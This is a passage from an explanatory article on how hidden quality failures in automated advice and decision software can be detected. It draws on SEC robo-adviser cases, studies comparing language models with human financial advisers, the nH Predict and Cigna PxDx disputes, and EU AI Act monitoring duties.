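A client with a poor investment portfolio may never find out that it is poor, because the account still grows in most years, only more slowly than it should. Automated advisers have managed people's savings for more than a decade, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, has documented several faults that clients had little chance of noticing. Human advisers also have serious faults, so an automated adviser that doesn't do what its provider promised can still be the better choice.

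### From questionnaire to portfolio

A robo-adviser is software that chooses and manages a client's investments. It typically works as follows:

1. The client answers questions about their age, their goals, when they will need the money, and how large a loss they could tolerate.
2. The software converts the answers into a split between shares, which usually earn more but vary more, and safer investments such as bonds.
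3. It buys funds that match the split, usually cheap ones that follow a whole market.
4. It rebalances the account when prices move. If shares were meant to be 60% of the portfolio and have grown to 66%, it sells some of them.
5. If the account is taxable, it may also look for losses that reduce the client's tax bill.

The fifth step, tax-loss harvesting, matters in two of the SEC's cases. Suppose a client paid $10,000 for a fund that is now worth $9,000. The software sells it and buys a very similar fund. The client's investments hardly change, but the client can set a $1,000 loss against taxable gains. US tax rules don't let the client use the loss yet if the trade is a wash sale, meaning that the client buys the same or a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days of the sale.

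Some services combine software with people. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* describes one from the US fund company Vanguard. The service draws up a plan based on the client's goals, risk tolerance and time horizon, and relies mainly on low-fee index funds. It charges 0.30% a year or less for the advice.

Most robo-advisers follow rules that their designers wrote and don't learn from advisers' past decisions. Language models are now entering the field. In October 2026, the investing platform M1 launched an AI adviser for households that wealth managers turn away. According to Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, the business advises on more than $1 billion and employs no human advisers. Many more people ask a chatbot. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of adults in the US and the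 UK report using language models for financial guidance.

### Why returns are a poor alarm

Suppose a robo-adviser's portfolio earns one percentage point less per year than a suitable benchmark, such as a cheap mix of index funds with the same risk. If $100,000 grows at 5% a year instead of 6%, the client has about $55,000 less after 20 years.

The client won't see a steady gap of one point, however. The portfolio and the benchmark hold different investments, so the account might be five points behind one year and three points ahead the next. If the yearly difference has a standard deviation of four points, the average difference over T years has a standard error of 4/√T. A shortfall of one point equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, when

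T = (2 / 0.25)² = 64 years

The 0.25 is the shortfall divided by the yearly variation. After 64 years, the measured shortfall has only about a 50% chance of crossing the threshold. An 80% chance would take about 129 years.

| Yearly shortfall | Wait if the difference varies by 4 points | Wait if it varies by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 256 years | 16 years |
| 1 point | 64 years | 4 years |
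| 3 points | 7 years | 5 months |

Clients can see their returns every day, without the delay in outcomes that affects the clinic, but each day's return contains very little information about the quality of the advice. A firm with 100,000 clients can't solve this by pooling their results. If all the portfolios were identical, 100,000 accounts would be no more informative than one, and most clients do hold much the same funds and fall behind in the same years.

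Firms can also choose which returns to publish. The robo-adviser Hedgeable compared its clients' performance with that of two competitors, but SEC (2018) found that Hedgeable had included fewer than 4% of its accounts, and that these had earned higher returns than average.

### Checking the process instead

An operator can find many faults much sooner by checking what the software did. Fees are the simplest example, because anyone can read a fund's charge before buying. A fund that charges one percentage point more than an equivalent fund will cost the client about that much more every year.

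Account statements also list cash from the first day, while the loss from holding it can take years to detect in returns. Suppose a portfolio holds 10% in cash, and its other investments are expected to earn five points a year more than cash. The client gives up about half a point a year. If the difference in annual return from the same portfolio without cash has a standard deviation of one point, it would take 16 years of returns to detect the loss.

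An operator can check suitability by giving the software invented clients and seeing whether someone who needs the money next year gets a safer portfolio than someone saving for 30 years. The operator can check for missed trades by applying the written rules to last month's prices and comparing the result with the trades the software made. This would show within a month if an account had only 10 of the 20 scans for tax losses it should have had.

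These checks compare the software with its rules, so they can't show whether the rules are good. They also work only if someone knows what the software is supposed to do and keeps the records needed to check it.

### Wealthfront's missing monitoring

From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, the robo-adviser Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid trades that might trigger a wash sale. The software had no such function, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). Wash sales could happen when Wealthfront rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade. Because the monitoring had never existed, comparing the software with its own past would not have revealed that it was missing.

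At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in tax-loss harvesting had some wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Few clients could have noticed them. For a client who harvested $3,000 of losses and paid tax at 25%, wash sales at that rate would have affected about $17 of tax savings, and a wash sale normally delays the savings rather than eliminating them.

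The SEC did not explain how the false statement was discovered, though staff from its examinations office assisted the investigation. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered other violations such as paying bloggers for referrals without proper disclosure. Like the other two firms, it settled without admitting or denying the findings. Searching the trading records for repurchases within 30 days would have revealed the problem in the first few months.

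### Schwab's cash

The broker Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. But the software put part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank and lent out at a higher rate than it paid clients. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients between March 2015 and November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash, although its own data showed that the cash would lower their returns for the same risk under most market conditions.

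The software did what Schwab wanted, so a test for bugs or drift would have found nothing. Clients could see how much cash they held, but not Schwab's analysis of what holding it would cost them. SEC examinations contributed to the investigation, and Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million.

Schwab defended the arrangement in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), saying that clients could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting the firm hold some of their money in cash, and that it didn't hide the fact that it earned revenue. That could be a fair bargain for a client who understands it, but a client comparing the service with one that charges a visible fee also needs to know how much holding the cash costs them.

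### Betterment's slower scans

Betterment's software originally scanned each client's account for tax losses on every trading day. In January 2016, because of constraints related to the volume of clients' trades, the company began scanning half of the accounts one day and the other half the next. It did not analyse how the change would affect clients or tell them about it. Some of its marketing still promised daily scans until it resumed them in spring 2019. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes this fault and two other kinds.

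| Fault | Period | Accounts that lost tax benefits | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans on alternate days | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | About $76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients who combined Betterment's portfolios with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors that switched harvesting off | November 2015 to January 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

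Betterment introduced the limits in the second row to reduce the risk of wash sales, so they may have been sensible. Its mistake was not telling clients that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings.

Both coding errors lasted more than two and a half years, and Betterment learned of them from people outside the company. A client's inquiry led it to the first in June 2018, and an outside investment adviser's inquiry led it to the second in January 2019. The adviser had also asked about the level of harvesting in its clients' accounts. Someone responsible for many accounts may notice an unusual lack of trades that the owner of one account can't.

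Betterment wrongly concluded that the first error had not harmed anyone. It told clients that the second might have affected them in 2018, although that error had begun in April 2016. SEC (2023) reports that an SEC examination later led to an investigation, and that the company agreed to pay $9 million, to be distributed to affected clients. ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023) quotes an expected median payout of less than $100.

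A daily list of accounts that had harvesting switched on but received no scan would have exposed the coding errors almost immediately. However, Betterment had not kept accurate records of which clients had switched it on before October 2017. In July 2017, it adopted a policy requiring its compliance staff to check whether software changes made its disclosures out of date. But the statements about daily scans remained for almost two more years, partly because the company had no adequate procedure for its engineers and compliance staff to keep each other informed.

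Betterment's software had fallen below its own earlier standard and the company's promises, but this doesn't show that clients would have done better with a person. That comparison requires evidence about human advisers, few of whom could check every client's account even every second day.

### Human advisers' own mistakes

People often blame bad financial advice on commissions, which reward advisers for selling expensive funds. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this by looking at how advisers invest their own money. If commissions were the only problem, advisers should keep the expensive funds they sell to clients out of their own accounts.

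Advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients' money. The data came from two Canadian firms with more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. In both their own and their clients' accounts, advisers traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and held too few kinds of investment. In the 2018 version of the paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that the funds in advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for clients' funds. Both groups earned about 3% a year less than passive investments with similar risk. Advisers kept these habits after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade.

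A model trained to copy these advisers could do so perfectly and still cost its clients 3% a year. A robo-adviser that follows simple rules and buys cheap index funds avoids most of that cost. The average client's account is 55,300 Canadian dollars, so 3% is about 1,660 Canadian dollars a year. Betterment's slower scans cost the average affected client about 76 US dollars over more than three years.

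The comparison has limits. Linnainmaa and colleagues warn that advisers at other firms and in other countries may behave differently, and that conflicts of interest may still matter for some of them. Results also varied by adviser. Clients of the tenth of advisers whose own portfolios performed worst earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the tenth whose portfolios performed best. Investment returns don't measure everything an adviser does, such as persuading a nervous client to start investing.

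### Which investors gained from automation

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied investors who began using software that recommends a portfolio based on their preferences and existing holdings. Those who had been poorly diversified bought more stocks, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns.

Investors who were already well diversified gained much less. According to an abstract of an earlier version, from ABFER's *Annual Conference*, an Asian finance meeting, the clear gains went to people who had held fewer than five stocks. Those who had held more than ten traded more after adopting the software, with no effect on their average performance. In both groups, the software reduced but did not eliminate common mistakes such as chasing recent trends.

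The investors chose whether to use the software, and those who did were more active and had more money, so some of the improvement could have other causes. Still, the pattern resembles the one among customer-service agents, where AI helped beginners most.

### Language models compared with advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared 190 professional advisers with nine language models. Each adviser and model received descriptions of the same ten fictional wealthy clients and, for each client, chose one of seven portfolios ranging from very safe to very risky. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most models chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall mix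 of recommendations.

Under the researchers' assumptions about returns, £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 with the average adviser's recommendation and £189,100 with the most cautious model's, which is 18% less. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the £230,700 to £190,300. If the fee were above 1.03%, the client would end up with more money by following even the most cautious model, provided the model was free.

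The study measures how closely the models match advisers, not how accurate they are. Advisers' choices partly reflected their own tastes. An earlier version of the study, *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), found that advisers who held more shares themselves also put more of their real clients' money into shares. The advisers answered in 2019 and early 2020 and mostly served very rich people, so their choices may not suit an ordinary saver. A model could also match the advisers' overall mix of portfolios while giving the risky ones to the wrong clients.

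The earlier version also shows how useful a process check can be. Choosing a portfolio one step safer lowered the expected return by about one percentage point a year, the same shortfall that would take 64 years to detect in the example above. But the researchers could measure the models' caution as soon as the models had answered questions about ten clients.

A financial adviser has to find out what a client wants before recommending anything. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, does this. Participants played one of three types of investor, each with three preferences that the adviser had to discover through conversation. The model identified 70% of the preferences, and a human expert identified 85%. For the risk-taking investor, the model identified 53%, close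 to the 50% expected from guessing, while the expert identified 89%. Some participants confused financial terms, and the model sometimes invented preferences when their answers were unclear or contradictory.

Participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. When the model had understood the investor, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.48 with an expert's. When it had not, the correlation was −0.23, so its advice tended to push them towards the wrong stocks. Yet they rated a version tailored to their preferences about the same as one that wasn't on nearly every question, including trust. They were also more willing to use an outgoing version than a conscientious one, although their rankings were worse after talking to the outgoing one.

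The model was tiny by current standards, and the human figure comes from a single expert who spoke to only nine participants. The result about clients' judgment is more likely to last, because it depends on people's knowledge of finance. Human involvement can mislead clients too. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which clients found AI-based advice more appealing when people were involved, mainly because of how the involvement felt and not because they believed it improved the advice. So an operator can't treat clients' trust as evidence of quality, whether or not a person is involved.

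Stronger models give sensible general advice. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for financial advice, gave the usable ones to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed its answers throughout their lives. Compared with what respondents were doing, the advice would lead to larger emergency savings, more investment in diversified funds, and less in individual stocks or cryptocurrency. Results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

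The model was weaker on details. It relied on round numbers, recommended unnecessarily sharp cuts in spending after a job loss, and let portfolios drift as prices changed. A basic robo-adviser corrects this drift automatically. A more detailed prompt improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing, so someone who replaced a robo-adviser with a chatbot could lose that safeguard without noticing.

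### When the same client gives a different answer

Advice from both robo-advisers and language models depends heavily on how clients describe their attitude to risk, and clients' answers change over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a US survey in which 41% of households chose a different answer two years later. In a laboratory study, a third of participants changed their answer by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10 after six months.

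In one study, researchers gave seven language models the profiles of 800 real households and changed only the answer about risk. This could substantially change the share of stocks the models recommended, especially for clients under 40. Asking three more questions about money made these changes smaller for some models, but there was no detectable reduction relative to how much the advice differed between people.

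One remedy is to move each answer towards the average, and to move it further when such answers are less reliable. Suppose the average answer is 5 and the reliability is 0.4. A client's answer of 9 is then corrected to 5 + 0.4 × (9 − 5) = 6.6. If the same client answers 5 next time, the corrected answer falls by 1.6 points instead of 4. With the measured reliability, this kind of correction would make the swings in advice 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller.

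The drawback of the correction is that a client who really wants a high-risk portfolio would get a more moderate one. The correction also complicates the finding that language models respond less than advisers to differences between clients, because a weaker response could be partly appropriate if those differences are mostly noise. The researchers regard whether to apply the correction as partly a question of clients' right to decide for themselves, and recommend retesting as a standard check on AI advisers. An operator could ask a sample of clients the risk question again after six months, run both answers through the software, and review the cases where the recommended portfolio changed although the client's circumstances had not.

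## What can regulators and other outsiders see?

SEC examiners found faults that most robo-adviser clients had missed, partly because examiners can demand a firm's records. Patients, customers and journalists usually don't have that power, so they learn about a replica from indirect signs, such as complaints and appeals. The operator may have little reason to tell them more.

### Why an operator might let quality fall

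Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain why a contractor may cut costs too far. In their model, a government pays a private company a fixed price to run a service such as a prison. The contract can specify the number of guards, but not everything that matters, such as how well they handle a fight. Effort e spent on cutting costs saves the company c(e), but it also lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. If each unit of effort costs 1, the best level for society satisfies

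c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

where c′ and b′ are the extra saving and the extra harm from one more unit of effort. The company keeps the savings but doesn't bear the harm, so it chooses the level at which

c′(e) = 1

and cuts costs too much whenever cutting them does harm.

Suppose a contractor runs the clinic's telephone line for a fixed fee, and the contract covers only waiting times. Replacing the nurses with software saves the contractor $4 a call. The switch does more harm than good if the extra mistakes cost callers $6 a call, but it is worthwhile if they cost $1. The contractor gains $4 either way, so the clinic can't infer anything about quality from its decision to switch. The model also supports using contractors in some cases, because it implies that a private company has more reason than a public employee to find ways of improving quality, since it can negotiate a higher price for them.

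Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see poor quality but can't enforce a contract against it. Often the buyer can't see it at all. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) describes "credence" qualities, which buyers can't judge even after normal use. One of its examples is the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. Economists now call such services credence goods. The clinic's advice is one, because a caller who waits a week and recovers doesn't know whether the advice was sound or just happened to turn out well.

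Human experts can exploit this too. A surgeon who earns money from operations may recommend too many, and software with no stake in the answer could give better advice.

Reputation can correct the problem if customers recognise bad work, or trust someone who does, and can go elsewhere. Programmers noticed when Claude Code became forgetful, but the clinic's callers can't compare its advice with what a nurse would have told them. Similarly, competition rewards the cheapest replica if buyers can compare prices but not error rates. If a hospital group tests several products on its own cases before buying, competition can reward accuracy instead.

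Liability deters harm only if people discover the harm and trace it to the decision that caused it. Suppose the clinic's software misses 60 more urgent callers a year than the nurses did, costing each of them $50,000 on average. The total harm is $3 million a year. If one in 50 of these callers wins full compensation, the clinic pays $60,000 a year, which won't deter it if the software saves $300,000 a year. The software would still save the clinic money unless at least one in ten won.

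### Complaints

People complain only if they suspect a mistake and think complaining is worth the trouble. Suppose a retailer's agents get 200 of 10,000 refund decisions wrong, and one in ten of the affected customers complains. The retailer receives 20 complaints. A replica gets 400 of 10,000 wrong, but it explains its refusals so fluently that only one in 25 of the affected customers complains. Complaints fall to 16 even though errors have doubled.

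Customers also have no reason to complain about mistakes in their favour. And complaints can rise for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a news story about the company or an easier complaints form. A sudden cluster of similar complaints is still worth investigating, because it may point to a particular fault.

### Appeals and nH Predict

An appeal is more informative than a complaint because someone reviews the decision. The best-known dispute over evidence from appeals concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, uses it in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health insurance, mainly to older people.

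In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and seven other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care. They allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which they describe as a 90% error rate, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

Both figures are weak. The plaintiffs state the first "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but haven't yet proved. For the second, they cite a study of a different market, the plans that people buy under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). KFF, a US health policy research group, gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval, and insurers partly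 or fully reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

Even if every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, neither pair of figures reveals the error rate.

| Share of all denials | Plaintiffs' figures | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 0.18% | 9.3% |
| Appealed and upheld | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| Never appealed | 99.8% | 88.5% |
| Possible error rate | 0.18% to 99.98% | 9.3% to 97.8% |

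The lower limit is correct if all the unappealed denials were right, and the upper limit if they were all wrong. The true figure is probably well inside the range, but we can't tell where from the appeals. If people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, 90% is too high. If the sickest patients are too ill to appeal, the unappealed denials could be wrong just as often.

A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have since sent the insurer new records. Appeals also don't reveal wrong approvals, since patients don't appeal when the insurer approves care they wanted.

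A regulator could estimate the share of denials that were wrong to within about five percentage points at little cost. Independent doctors would need to review 400 denials chosen at random, whether or not anyone had appealed. To find out whether the tool had made decisions worse, the regulator would need a second sample from before the insurer used it.

Insurers now have to publish more data, but only as totals. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. KFF found that the totals don't show which services insurers refused. Its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* says the Medicare Advantage data on approvals, denials and appeals largely repeat what insurers already reported.

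### UnitedHealth's reply and the state of the case

UnitedHealth Group denies both allegations about appeals in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It adds that the claim about 90% of denials seems to rest on data from the whole market, including other insurers' plans.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's information and decides. The company describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps people plan for future care.

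If doctors make the decisions, the tool isn't a replica. If the plaintiffs are right that staff had to follow its predictions, the doctors' review was a formality. Appeals can't show which account is true, because a denial looks the same from outside either way.

The court may never need to decide whether the tool is accurate. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs pursue those for breach of contract and bad faith. The main question left is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, which doesn't depend on how accurate the tool is.

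The case could still produce a useful comparison of records from before and after UnitedHealth began using nH Predict on these patients. UnitedHealth argued that the earlier records were irrelevant. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of evidence requests (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the order gives the plaintiffs earlier records as a baseline.

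ArentFox Schiff also mentions a Senate report that found denial rates had more than doubled. The rise shows that decisions changed, but not necessarily for the worse, since the earlier approvals could have been too generous. A fair comparison would have to score old and new decisions by the same medical standard. It would also have to allow for other changes. For example, naviHealth, the company behind the tool, took over managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so a difference could come from the new management instead of the tool.

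No court has yet allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for this and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may move, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). A trial would come at least four years after the plaintiffs first sued. The insurer Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*).

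### Staff disclosures

Much of what outsiders know about nH Predict comes from the health news site STAT, which obtained internal documents and spoke to staff. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping the length of patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no room for judgment if the goal applied to each patient, but they could still have extended some stays and shortened others if it applied to the average across many patients. A leaked target shows what managers wanted, but finding out how closely staff followed it requires comparing individual predictions with actual stays.

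Disclosures also come disproportionately from unhappy employees, who may pass on the most damaging documents and leave out the rest. And they depend on there being employees who still do the work, as the disclosures at Commonwealth Bank did.

### Decision times at Cigna

The time a reviewer spends on each case can reveal that they are signing off decisions without properly checking them. PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna, compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna covers for it. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal records, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

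At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full-time for the two months. Nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors didn't examine these cases individually.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Patients may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's point about simple matching is somewhat persuasive, because a good matching rule could be right nearly every time, and a doctor who read each file might then change very few decisions. Regulators can tell from the timing whether a person reviewed the case, but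 they can't tell whether the decision was right.

A reasonable average review time can also mislead. If a doctor signs 90 cases after one second each and ten others after ten minutes each, the average is about a minute. A regulator should therefore ask for the time spent on every case, though a reviewer can still leave a file open without reading it.

Outsiders rarely get such records without a leak or a court order. Patients are suing Cigna in California over PxDx, and a *Minute Order* (2026) gives the company until 23 December to oppose their request to sue as a class.

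### Incident reports and the NIST findings

Incident reports over-represent dramatic failures. A chatbot that recommends a poison will probably make the news, while 60 extra missed diagnoses spread over a year may look unrelated. The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues found this problem across deployed AI. Workshop participants told NIST that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and the public databases each use their own inclusion criteria. One paper in the review raises the question of how incident reports could capture harm that affects thousands of people but may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

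Participants also described a "lack of incentives to report incidents". A company that reports its errors may face lawsuits and bad publicity, while a competitor that never looks for errors has none to report. A high number of reported incidents can therefore indicate careful monitoring. Some companies have legitimate reasons to keep records private, since activity logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent.

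NIST's report leaves open who should do the monitoring. Outside evaluations are often one-off, and one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks when there are so many compliance failures. Developers also have little reason to build monitoring tools that customers won't pay for. The report lists these problems for further research and doesn't require anyone to solve them.

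### What the EU AI Act requires after launch

The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties, mostly for "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts emergency patients, assesses people's creditworthiness, or assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. The clinic's software could well count as high-risk. A retailer's refund software and an ordinary robo-adviser aren't on the list, and a private insurer's tool for deciding claims may not be either.

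The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. These are the main duties that are relevant to hidden declines in quality:

| Duty | Who has it | What they must check or report |
|---|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements throughout its life |
| Monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Whether the system works as the provider's instructions describe, and whether it poses a risk |
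| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider, with deployers passing on what they find | Death, serious harm to health and certain other harms |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some other deployers | Likely harm to people's fundamental rights, before first use |

Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Deployers must have competent people oversee the system and must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Regulators can ask for these logs, which might reveal a case like Cigna's without a leak. But if outcomes take a year to arrive, the logs may already have been deleted.

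The original timetable applied the duties to most listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An operator should check the current legal text before assuming that a duty applies. A system already in use on the starting date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

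### Whether any duty requires a comparison with the experts

None of the four duties requires an operator to compare a replica with the people it replaced. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in its instructions. If the clinic's nurses caught 95% of urgent callers and the software keeps catching 90%, the rate its supplier states, monitoring will show no problem.

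Incident reports wouldn't reveal the difference either, because even software as good as the nurses would lead to some incidents. To show that the software is worse, someone would have to compare its incident rate with the nurses' rate, which the Act doesn't require anyone to have measured.

EU law on medical devices comes somewhat closer to requiring a comparison with the experts being replaced. A manufacturer's clinical evaluation has to consider the alternative treatments available, which could lead the manufacturer to compare its software with clinicians. But the comparison doesn't have to include the nurses a clinic is about to replace, or the people who call them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires physicians to judge the AI's decisions on real patients, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often physicians make mistakes when they renew prescriptions themselves.
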